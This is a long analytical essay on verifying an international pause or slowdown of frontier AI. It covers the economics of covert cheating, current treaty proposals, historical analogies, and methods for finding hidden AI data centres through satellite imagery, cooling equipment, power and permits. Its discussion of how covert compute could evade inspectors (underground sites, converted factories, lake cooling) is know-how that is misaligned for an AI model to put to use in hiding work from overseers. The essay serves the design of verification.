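A short pause does little for a secret project that starts behind. Six months at 30% of normal speed gains it 0.15 years of progress, and the leaders pull away again when the pause ends. But a front-runner that secretly keeps working after announcing a stop has no gap to close. It is ahead from the first day, and after two years at the same 30% speed it is 0.6 years ahead of everyone who obeyed. An inspector with limited time should probably look first at the companies that were leading when the limit took effect.

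### When cheating pays

Whether a developer would take these odds depends on what it stands to win and lose. Let p be the chance that inspectors catch it before the project pays off. Cheating pays if

(1 − p) × gain > p × penalty

where the gain is how much better off the developer would be than if it had complied. With the 20% yearly detection rate, p over 3.3 years is about 52%, so cheating pays if the gain is more than about 1.1 times the penalty.

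To deter cheating, the chance of being caught has to exceed gain / (gain + penalty). If the gain equals the penalty, a 50% chance is enough. If the gain is ten times the penalty, the chance has to be 91%, and inspectors would need to find about half of all hidden projects each year to reach that level over 3.3 years. A developer that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might value the gain at far more than ten times any fine or trade sanction.

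Detection counts only if it comes before a project produces a system that makes its owner too strong to punish. Deterrence also depends on the cheat's own estimate of the chance of being caught. An inspector that keeps its best methods secret may catch more projects but deter fewer, because a government that underestimates the risk will go ahead.

Inspectors have incentives too. Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit, always detects cheating, and prevents 100 units of harm when it does. Once the inspector thinks the chance of cheating is below 1%, the inspection no longer seems worth the money. But if inspections stop, cheating becomes attractive again. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and the solution is for inspectors to commit in advance to inspecting even when they expect to find nothing. That commitment is hard to defend when budgets are set, especially after ten years without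 finding any cheating.

### What the current proposals would forbid

A developer tempted to cheat will look for whatever the rules make valuable and inspectors find hard to see, and that differs between proposals.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Developers have already exceeded the proposed ceiling. Training DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

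The chip limit would let an owner keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster would reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. The owner could therefore skip approval fairly easily, but couldn't carry out a banned run in any reasonable time.

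Under this draft, the temptation to hide work is greater for research on algorithms. A cap on training operations doesn't stop better algorithms from getting more capability out of each operation, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. A researcher who breaks that rule can use the discovery in a training run of legal size, and an inspector would find little evidence of the thinking behind it.

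Scher and colleagues don't think one country could do this alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up a couple of years into a pact between the two countries without global enforcement. States that joined could get benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A state caught cheating would presumably lose these benefits, which would add to the penalty.

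*Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would let frontier AI keep advancing. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Because research is shared, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would tell chip makers to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to make sure they comply.

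Under *Plan A*, a hidden project would have to catch up with others that were still advancing, which puts it in the less promising rows of the table. But it could read everyone else's results, so it might move at well above 0.3 of normal speed. The easiest way to cheat would be to use the shared research while quietly holding back one's own best ideas, which a company could do without any hidden chips.

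The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the recommendations by Fist and colleagues, was responding to a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter asked the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI research, meaning research done by AI systems. IFP calls the word "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional version. Analysts would identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and compute into spreading existing AI more widely, or into research on safety and on society's ability to withstand AI-enabled attacks.

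IFP says that capabilities might still improve much faster under this arrangement than they do today. In the model's terms, f might not fall at all, in which case a hidden project would have little to gain. But companies would be tempted to mislabel their work. Much safety research also makes systems more capable, so a company told to move chips from capabilities research to safety research could change the description of its work more than the work itself. An incentive that depended on honest labels would systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and so fail one of IFP's own criteria for policy.

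Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the industry to slow down without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
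- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would adopt them too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In that kind of slowdown, companies would keep developing more advanced AI at full speed without customers seeing it. Evaluators working inside AI companies would notice, but only at the companies that let them in.

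In November, Amodei (2026) followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which gives principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic had done voluntarily. He writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example of doing it responsibly, and that this makes others race as well. The objection matters for concealment because a company convinced that it is the responsible one can easily excuse continuing in private. It can tell itself that its rivals' obedience makes the world no safer unless it stays ahead.

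### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China don't yet have an agreement on speed that either could break. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they had set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined exchanges on testing advanced models before release, human control and direct reporting of serious incidents. He didn't say whether the channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

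Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the Chinese account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found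 no major breakthrough.

The military understanding is unwritten and unmonitored, so the chance of being caught breaking it is close to zero. It may still hold because commanders have their own reasons to keep machines from starting major operations, though even that isn't certain. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A limit on how capable AI may become would have much less self-interest behind it.

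The political climate doesn't favour such a limit. Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, and Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries' data centres. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. IFP suggests using the bilateral dialogue to prepare guidelines and verification measures now, so that they are ready if the two governments ever want a limit.

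### Would a pause drive the work underground?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, argued in 2023 that a pause would drive AI development underground. She predicted that illegal laboratories would appear inside the countries that paused, use computers in countries that hadn't, and care less about safety than the legal ones. She also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join companies in laxer countries, perhaps by working remotely. Governments outside the pause would see a chance to get ahead and would court investment, while a government could also sign a pause agreement and secretly continue development. She argued that all of this would become harder to prevent as chips got cheaper.

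In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI accepts that a rogue actor, perhaps a state, might develop AI in secret and be the first to reach superintelligence. It replies that governments can track chip sales, that a large training cluster needs immense amounts of energy and a custom building, both hard to hide, and that a ban would remove the business incentive. It wants an international treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. It also thinks that non-state actors could not gather the resources in secret until at least a decade after the big technology companies can build such a system, but it gives no calculation to support that figure.

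Belrose and PauseAI are partly judging different policies. Belrose assumes a pause would leave out some capable countries, because she thinks a worldwide one is very unlikely and would need a dangerous amount of global power to enforce. PauseAI defends a worldwide pause. It agrees that a national pause might fail, and says that an international one without proper enforcement could be worse than none. So their main dispute is whether governments can get an enforceable treaty. Current evidence from Washington and Beijing supports Belrose's assumption for the near future. Her forecast of what would follow is less certain, because it treats several different responses as one.

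A developer that doesn't want to slow down can hide the work, move it abroad or continue it inside the company, and these options cost very different amounts.

| | Hiding the work | Moving it abroad | Continuing inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | New chips and buildings, without ordinary investors | New or rented data centres, perhaps with help from the host government | Chips already in place |
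| Revenue | None from the secret system | Sales wherever the product is still legal | Existing products go on selling |
| Customers | None who know what they are buying | May lose those at home | Keeps them |
| Staff | Few, carefully chosen, unable to publish | Those willing to move or work remotely | Already employed, and many of them know |

Hiding is the most expensive option. At the price that Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion before buildings or power. Private investors rarely put up that much without knowing what it is for, and a company that told them would have many people to keep quiet. It also couldn't sell the results without revealing them. PauseAI's point about the business incentive is strongest here, but it has little force against a government, which can pay out of taxes and wants the system for its own use.

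Governments also have the best chance of evading chip tracking. PauseAI's argument relies on the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan controlling the supply, but China is building its own chip industry. Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind. If he is right, the argument holds for now and weakens later. *Plan A* estimates that its methods would find about 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves open how much a state could do with the rest.

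A company can move abroad openly, so better detection would not prevent it. This is possible only if at least one country with enough chips and electricity stays outside the agreement. The company would keep some of its revenue but might lose its home market, and it would have to persuade engineers with families and mortgages to follow. Remote work would make this easier for staff, but they would still be subject to the law at home. The home government can also restrict access to chips. The American rules of November 2026 do this for Chinese customers, and a country that had paused could use similar rules to stop its own companies from renting compute abroad. The rules also show that officials already consider cross-border compute rental a serious gap.

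Continuing the work inside the company is by far the cheapest option, because the chips, staff and customers are already there and revenue from older models covers the costs. If the rule covers only the release of new systems, this doesn't break it. The company also keeps some of its business incentive, because it can use a new model it can't sell to write software and design experiments, or keep it ready for when the limit ends. A six-month pause with a fixed end date would give every company a reason to prepare for that date. PauseAI wants the pause to last until there is broad agreement on how to develop such systems safely, which removes the fixed date, though companies might still hope for the pause to end.

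The weakness of this course is that many people would witness it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work beside the staff at laboratories and data centres and can question them, and argues that this would make it extremely hard to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do something similar. A regulator could therefore do most about the kind of evasion that is easiest for a company, provided the rules cover internal development as well as release.

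Belrose's prediction therefore seems most plausible for states that hide work and for companies that continue it in-house. A crowd of illegal private laboratories seems less likely, because very few organisations could pay for frontier training without customers. The danger would come from the few that could. Her strongest argument is that enforcement gets harder over time. Cheaper chips and better methods would make hidden training cheaper, so more organisations could do it.

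### A treaty without inspectors

The best-known case of a state cheating on a ban of this sort is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union sponsored it along with the United States and Britain. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969.

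The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By the time the convention came into force in March 1975, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially worked on vaccines and other medical products but secretly helped to develop weapons from diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height, the wider weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

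In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly the following year but couldn't prove them. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments took the matter up privately with Soviet leaders, and their experts visited several institutes in January 1991. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

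Pasechnik defected about fourteen and a half years after the treaty entered into force. Under the model's 20% yearly detection rate, a project would have only a 4% chance of staying undetected that long. With a rate of about 5%, the chance would be roughly 50%. But if the outbreak in Sverdlovsk counts as detection, the secret lasted four years. Western governments then had grounds for suspicion but no way to settle the question, so the programme went on for another decade.

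The penalty was small too. Even with Pasechnik's evidence, the American and British governments chose quiet diplomacy, partly because they didn't want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, while he was ending the Cold War. Because cheating was unlikely to be proved and other governments were reluctant to punish it, even a small gain could make it worthwhile for the Soviet Union. Fear also played a part. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own. The United States really had given up its programme, but he had no way to check that either.

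Large AI training runs should be easier for inspectors to detect than biological weapons work. A laboratory can grow bacteria for weapons with much the same equipment it uses for vaccines, whereas a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The MIRI draft and *Plan A* are also built around verification, which the 1972 convention lacked. Research on algorithms is closer to biology, since it may need only modest equipment and has many innocent uses.

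A country could gain much more by cheating on an AI treaty than by cheating on a biological weapons treaty. A secret stock of anthrax was no use to the Soviet Union in peacetime and couldn't deter an enemy who didn't know about it. A secret AI system could do useful work every day, including helping to build its successor. So an AI treaty would probably need better detection than a biological weapons treaty would have needed, even if AI is easier to detect.

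### A moratorium that held

Scientists have also stopped dangerous work voluntarily, with no inspectors and apparently no cheating. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One might have given bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses into bacteria, including DNA from tumour viruses.

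In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that scientists should keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. No breach of the moratorium is known.

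The scientists had little to gain by cheating. Academic biologists are rewarded for publishing experiments, and nobody could publish a forbidden one without admitting to it. The field was small enough that its members knew who was working on what, and many depended on public grants. The moratorium covered a narrow set of experiments and lasted seven months, and a conference was already planned for its end.

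Compliance weakened as the work became more valuable. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were competing with a group at Harvard to clone the gene for rat insulin, a step toward making human insulin in bacteria. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into a cell, which NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and the journal *Science* reported the breach the same year. It was a fairly technical violation of the guidelines and happened after the moratorium had ended. But it came within three years of the letter, in a race that could lead to a commercial product.

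This is even more true of AI companies. They are rewarded for using and selling what they build, and the decline in publication shows that they can do both without telling anyone how they built it. They answer to investors, and their rivals include companies under a hostile government, whom they don't meet at conferences as the biologists of 1974 met each other. Berg and his colleagues were asking people to wait only until February, while a pause on AI might have to last for years, until researchers had solved problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

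## Whether a large AI data centre can be hidden

A pause that lasts for years can't depend on goodwill, so somebody has to look for developers who continue. The easiest thing to look for is a large AI data centre, because the largest hold hundreds of thousands of chips and need as much electricity as a city.

Satellite photographs don't show what a data centre's chips are computing, but inspectors may not need to know this under an agreement. If each government has handed over a list of declared sites, meaning data centres that their owners have reported and opened to checks, any large data centre missing from the list needs an explanation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors have to find such a site and recognise it as a data centre, and recognising it is easier than finding it.

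### What a large site shows from outside

Inspectors have the best chance of finding a large data centre while it is being built. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the sites tracked in a public database by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of power. During that time, free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, can show cleared land and new buildings.

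A building's purpose is harder to see in satellite images than the building itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows fenced yards and storage units five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. But a housing development was going up nearby, and nothing in the image identifies the yards as the start of a data centre. Later images were more useful because analysts then had a claim to check. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have neared completion around August.

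Finished data halls and warehouses are both very large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Trucks and loading bays around the edges suggest a warehouse. Analysts mostly identify a data hall by the equipment next to it.

The size of a data centre's substation gives a rough idea of how much power the site can take. In America, a substation usually looks like a grey concrete lot with transformers and metal frames on it. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built the original Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. An analyst for the Federation of American Scientists inferred that one substation there could supply about 150 MW, because it was the same size as another whose planned capacity was public, and the estimate was about right. But a substation may serve a neighbouring site instead, and in China and the Gulf substations are often inside buildings. Power lines can also run underground.

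The largest sites may start without a grid connection. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) notes that the biggest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts that would generate their own power off the grid. Epoch expects nearly every site to connect to the grid eventually, but an inspector who checked only grid connections might not find a site until after it had started running.

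On-site generators are visible too. Gas turbines have cylindrical exhaust stacks and square air intakes, while backup diesel generators look like rows of shipping containers. Aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35 turbines at Colossus, although xAI's permits covered only 15. The company began removing the extra ones after residents complained. But power stations also have turbines, and hospitals and factories have backup diesels, so generators alone don't identify a data centre.

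Cooling equipment is the most informative sign, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans on top, and cooling towers have a few fans several metres across. Other industries and non-AI data centres also use both, but the amount of cooling helps to tell them apart. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia where only two of the three zones have the cooling capacity typical of AI work.

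Some AI data centres have no obvious cooling equipment on the outside, even though their builders weren't trying to hide them. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no visible fans but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch thinks this design will become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

Satellites can also photograph heat directly. The Federation of American Scientists leaves this to future research, but notes that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at up to 3.5 metres per pixel. Warm walls, chillers and transformers would suggest that a site was running, which is hard to tell from ordinary photographs. Foundries are hot too, so a thermal image would be more useful for a supposedly empty building than for one in an industrial zone.

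Finally, paperwork can reveal a data centre. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the address, the owner and the capacity of each generator. Analysts often use total backup capacity to estimate peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak. Plans also change after a permit is granted, and a site's paperwork may be in more than one place. For example, the gas turbines for Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, are across the state line in Mississippi.

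No single feature distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a nearby substation.

### Estimating power from fans

Once Epoch's analysts have found a site, they estimate its power from the cooling equipment. They identify the type, count the units and measure the fans, then look up how much heat such a unit can remove, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas do the rest:

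IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment needs. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

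One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Cooling capacity lies between the power the computers use and the building's total power. If the total is 1.2 times the computers' power (a PUE of 1.2), the computers could draw between about 175 and 210 MW.

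Omaha is an unusually good match. Going by product specifications, an estimate could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two. Where Epoch had a reference figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, and Epoch says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But Epoch tuned its model partly on those same reference figures, so the model may be less accurate on a new site. The figures also come from sites about which someone had published information, and an owner determined to hide a site would not publish any.

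Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. When Epoch treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Even Epoch AI's best-documented estimates rely heavily on company disclosure. *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 946 MW from June 2026. Epoch started from the S-1, the document SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public, which implied at least 830 MW for the servers, and added its usual 14% for other IT equipment. The visible cooling equipment pointed to about 850 MW and the power equipment to about 900 MW. Without the filing, an analyst would have been about 10% too low, which is close enough for most purposes. But a covert project wouldn't file an S-1, so an inspector would have no company figure to confirm an estimate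 based on the cooling equipment.

### How much power 500,000 H100-equivalents need

The same site gives a way to judge how conspicuous a large hidden project would be. On 30 November 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Then

1,246,000 kW / 1,475,000 = about 0.845 kW for each H100-equivalent

500,000 × 0.845 kW = about 422 MW

Cooling and other overheads would bring the whole site's power draw to about 510 to 590 MW, for a ratio of total power to computing power (PUE) of roughly 1.2 to 1.4. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

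Epoch AI had used the lower figure of 946 MW since the summer, and its overview of 27 November still listed it, alongside 1.112 million H100-equivalents of compute. That works out at 0.851 kW per H100-equivalent, or 425 MW for 500,000. The two versions therefore give different sizes for Colossus 2 but the same power per H100-equivalent. The increase is most likely due to construction, since Epoch had already projected that a third building would take the site to 1,531 MW early in 2027.

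An inspector would have to work backwards from power to chips, which is less precise. If an inspector estimated 422 MW from the fans, and the true figure was within a factor of 1.4 of that, the site would draw between about 300 and 590 MW and could hold 360,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. This range assumes chips as efficient as those in Memphis, but a few of Epoch's estimates show that other chips need quite different amounts of power. The figures for the sites run by Amazon and Google's customers come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database.

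| Site | Main chips | Power for each H100-equivalent | Power for 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 0.72 kW | 360 MW |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 0.85 kW | 420 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1.27 kW | 630 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 2.10 kW | 1,050 MW |

Uncertainty about which chips a site uses can affect a compute estimate more than miscounting its fans. In November 2026 Epoch changed its view of which chips were in another Huawei site, at Wuhu, and cut its estimate of the site's compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

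As a side effect, American export controls can make a hidden Chinese project much easier to spot. If it had to rely on Huawei's current chips, it would need about two and a half times as much power as a project using Nvidia's latest. A project with smuggled Nvidia chips would not have that disadvantage, and tracing chips through sales records would then matter more than looking at buildings.

### What the public lists leave out

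In November 2025, Epoch's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 86 sites and 44% in September 2026. By the end of November the database had 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch estimates that it covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December.

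The other 54% isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site in the United States generally has to be on track to reach about 100 MW to be included. The threshold is lower abroad. Epoch also says that smaller data centres are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount of compute.

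A bigger problem for an inspector is the uncertainty in Epoch's coverage, which has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. As of late 2025, chip makers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, so a hidden stock of 500,000 would have been about 3% of the total. The uncertainty is many times larger than that. With only public data, nobody can find a covert project by adding up the known sites and seeing what is missing.

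The Federation of American Scientists' report examines only Ajman and Colossus, so it can't serve as a second count of the world's data centres. Its author also contributed to Epoch's database, so it isn't a fully independent test of Epoch's method. For Colossus, it reports Epoch-style estimates of about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. It does offer an independent opinion on finding sites, concluding that satellite photographs are poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch because the buildings can look too generic.

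Uptime Intelligence has identified more than 350 publicly announced projects above 100 MW since early 2021, many of them not yet built. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) cites a Chinese state-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. These counts are based on announcements, so they are of little use for finding unannounced sites.

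### Open countries and closed ones

Epoch's analysts usually have a lead before they look at a satellite image. For example, they knew from a news report that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings from similar ones Amazon had built in Indiana. Local permit databases can then supply an exact address. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that state and local rules vary, so even American records are incomplete. Still, an American company could keep a 400 MW site secret only if the utility, the county, the builders and the neighbours all missed it or kept quiet.

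Outsiders know quite a lot about some Chinese data centres, even though a closed state can keep permits secret and punish people who talk. Huawei's Horinger campus began with an official ceremony in October 2023. Epoch judged that one building was running after seeing coloured smears on its cooling fans in satellite images. These smears appear when the blades are turning, because the camera records different colours at slightly different moments. At another building, analysts also considered the cars parked in front. They learned from a local government notice in September 2026 that a third building had passed its completion checks.

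News of a site can get out much earlier than that. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that a site of about one gigawatt may start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028.

Both cases show that outsiders can identify the equipment at a Chinese site without its owner's help, once they know where to look. They are weak evidence about covert projects, because China was not trying very hard to hide these sites and local governments like to advertise investment.

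A secret AI data centre would be hard to find in a country with many legitimate data centres. China had 633 large and very large ones in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Suppose one more were secretly training AI, and analysts could correctly clear 95% of the innocent sites by examining their power and cooling. About 32 innocent sites would remain under suspicion alongside the guilty one. Analysts would then need site visits or other evidence to tell them apart, and a government might refuse visits to all 33 for reasons unrelated to AI.

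The record of detecting nuclear weapons sites is mixed but mostly encouraging. CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program* (2021) describes how private researchers used commercial images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China, a month after another silo field was discovered. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) reports that open-source researchers found 320 silos in 2021. China had strong reasons to keep the silos secret, but it had started building them in the open, where researchers without security clearances could find them.

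On the other hand, China had an underground submarine base for nearly three decades before the public saw it, when the Federation of American Scientists published commercial satellite images after years of rumours. Foreign intelligence services may have known about the base earlier, though, and a treaty could rely on their sources as well as on commercial photographs.

That difference partly explains why two accounts of satellite detection seem to conflict. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, which argues for a worldwide halt, says governments could probably find most large data centres, at home or abroad. The Federation of American Scientists is writing about analysts who rely on commercial images and may pay thousands of dollars for a single recent one. A government can photograph whole regions repeatedly and combine the pictures with intercepted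 messages and informants' reports. It could probably do much better than Epoch, although no public test shows by how much.

The optimistic account also assumes that a frontier AI will keep needing more than 100,000 chips. But 100,000 H100-equivalents as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would need only about 85 MW, which is already below the size at which Epoch starts to miss sites.

### Underground sites

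A data centre built inside a mountain has no visible roof, but it still needs power and a way to get rid of heat. The advocates of a halt estimate that the diesel generators at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military command centre built into rock in Colorado, could power around 10,000 of the most advanced chips. That is 2% of the number in the worked example if each chip counts as one H100-equivalent.

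A data centre running on diesel generators would need regular fuel deliveries. One estimate is one tanker truck a day for 10,000 chips, or 50 a day for half a million. That may be too low. A good generator gets about 4 kWh from a litre of diesel, so supplying 420 MW around the clock for half a million chips would burn about 2.5 million litres a day, or some 70 tankers' worth. A power line would avoid the traffic, but such lines are usually above ground, and burying one takes conspicuous digging. Gas comes through a pipe, so an inspector would look for turbines and exhaust stacks instead of trucks. Nuclear plants could also supply the power, but governments have long experience of watching for new ones.

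The heat is at least as hard to hide. Carrying away 420 MW with water that warms by 10°C takes about ten cubic metres a second, the flow of a small river. A lake or river can absorb the heat, but the water comes out warm, and inspectors could look for it in thermal images.

Underground construction could still hide a smaller project, or one with a convincing explanation for its power supply and waste heat. Presenting the site as a military headquarters would explain the fences, guards and digging, but it would be harder to explain why a headquarters needed half as much electricity as San Diego.

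### The military complex near Beijing

The best-known suggestion of this kind concerns a complex under construction southwest of Beijing. Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* describes a site of about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon. Military experts expect it to replace an existing Chinese military command centre in the Western Hills.

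Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, thinks Beijing Military City could also be cover for a secret data centre. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, he argues that the site has ample space, a reason for tight security and signs of underground construction. It is close to a lake that could cool the data centre and partly mask its heat. He adds that AI training works best on a single large campus, because sending signals between distant sites causes delays.

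All of that shows only that the site would be suitable. Webster himself writes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and he describes his review of the possible signs as preliminary and non-specialist. He also notes that a government running a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence, but this applies equally to any large secure site in China, so it isn't evidence for this one.

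The claim would become more credible if analysts found more new substations or cooling equipment than a headquarters would need, or an unexpectedly warm lake. Finding none of these would be evidence against a project of hundreds of megawatts, but weaker evidence than at a desert site, because there is a lot of ordinary electrical equipment on the edge of Beijing. For now, it is reasonable for an intelligence agency to check the complex, but there is no good reason to believe that it contains an AI data centre.

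### Old factories and heavy users of power

Converting an existing industrial building requires clearing little or no land, which removes the clearest early warning of a new data centre. xAI filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 graphics processors in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. That gave analysts about four months to notice the project, whereas a new gigawatt campus takes years to build. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* treats this fast reuse of industrial structures as part of the company's general approach, so a converted factory isn't suspicious in itself.

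The factory that became Colossus kept its walls but gained turbines, substations, chillers and cooling towers outside, which analysts later used to identify it. Converting an existing building makes a data centre harder to notice during construction but does little to disguise it afterwards.

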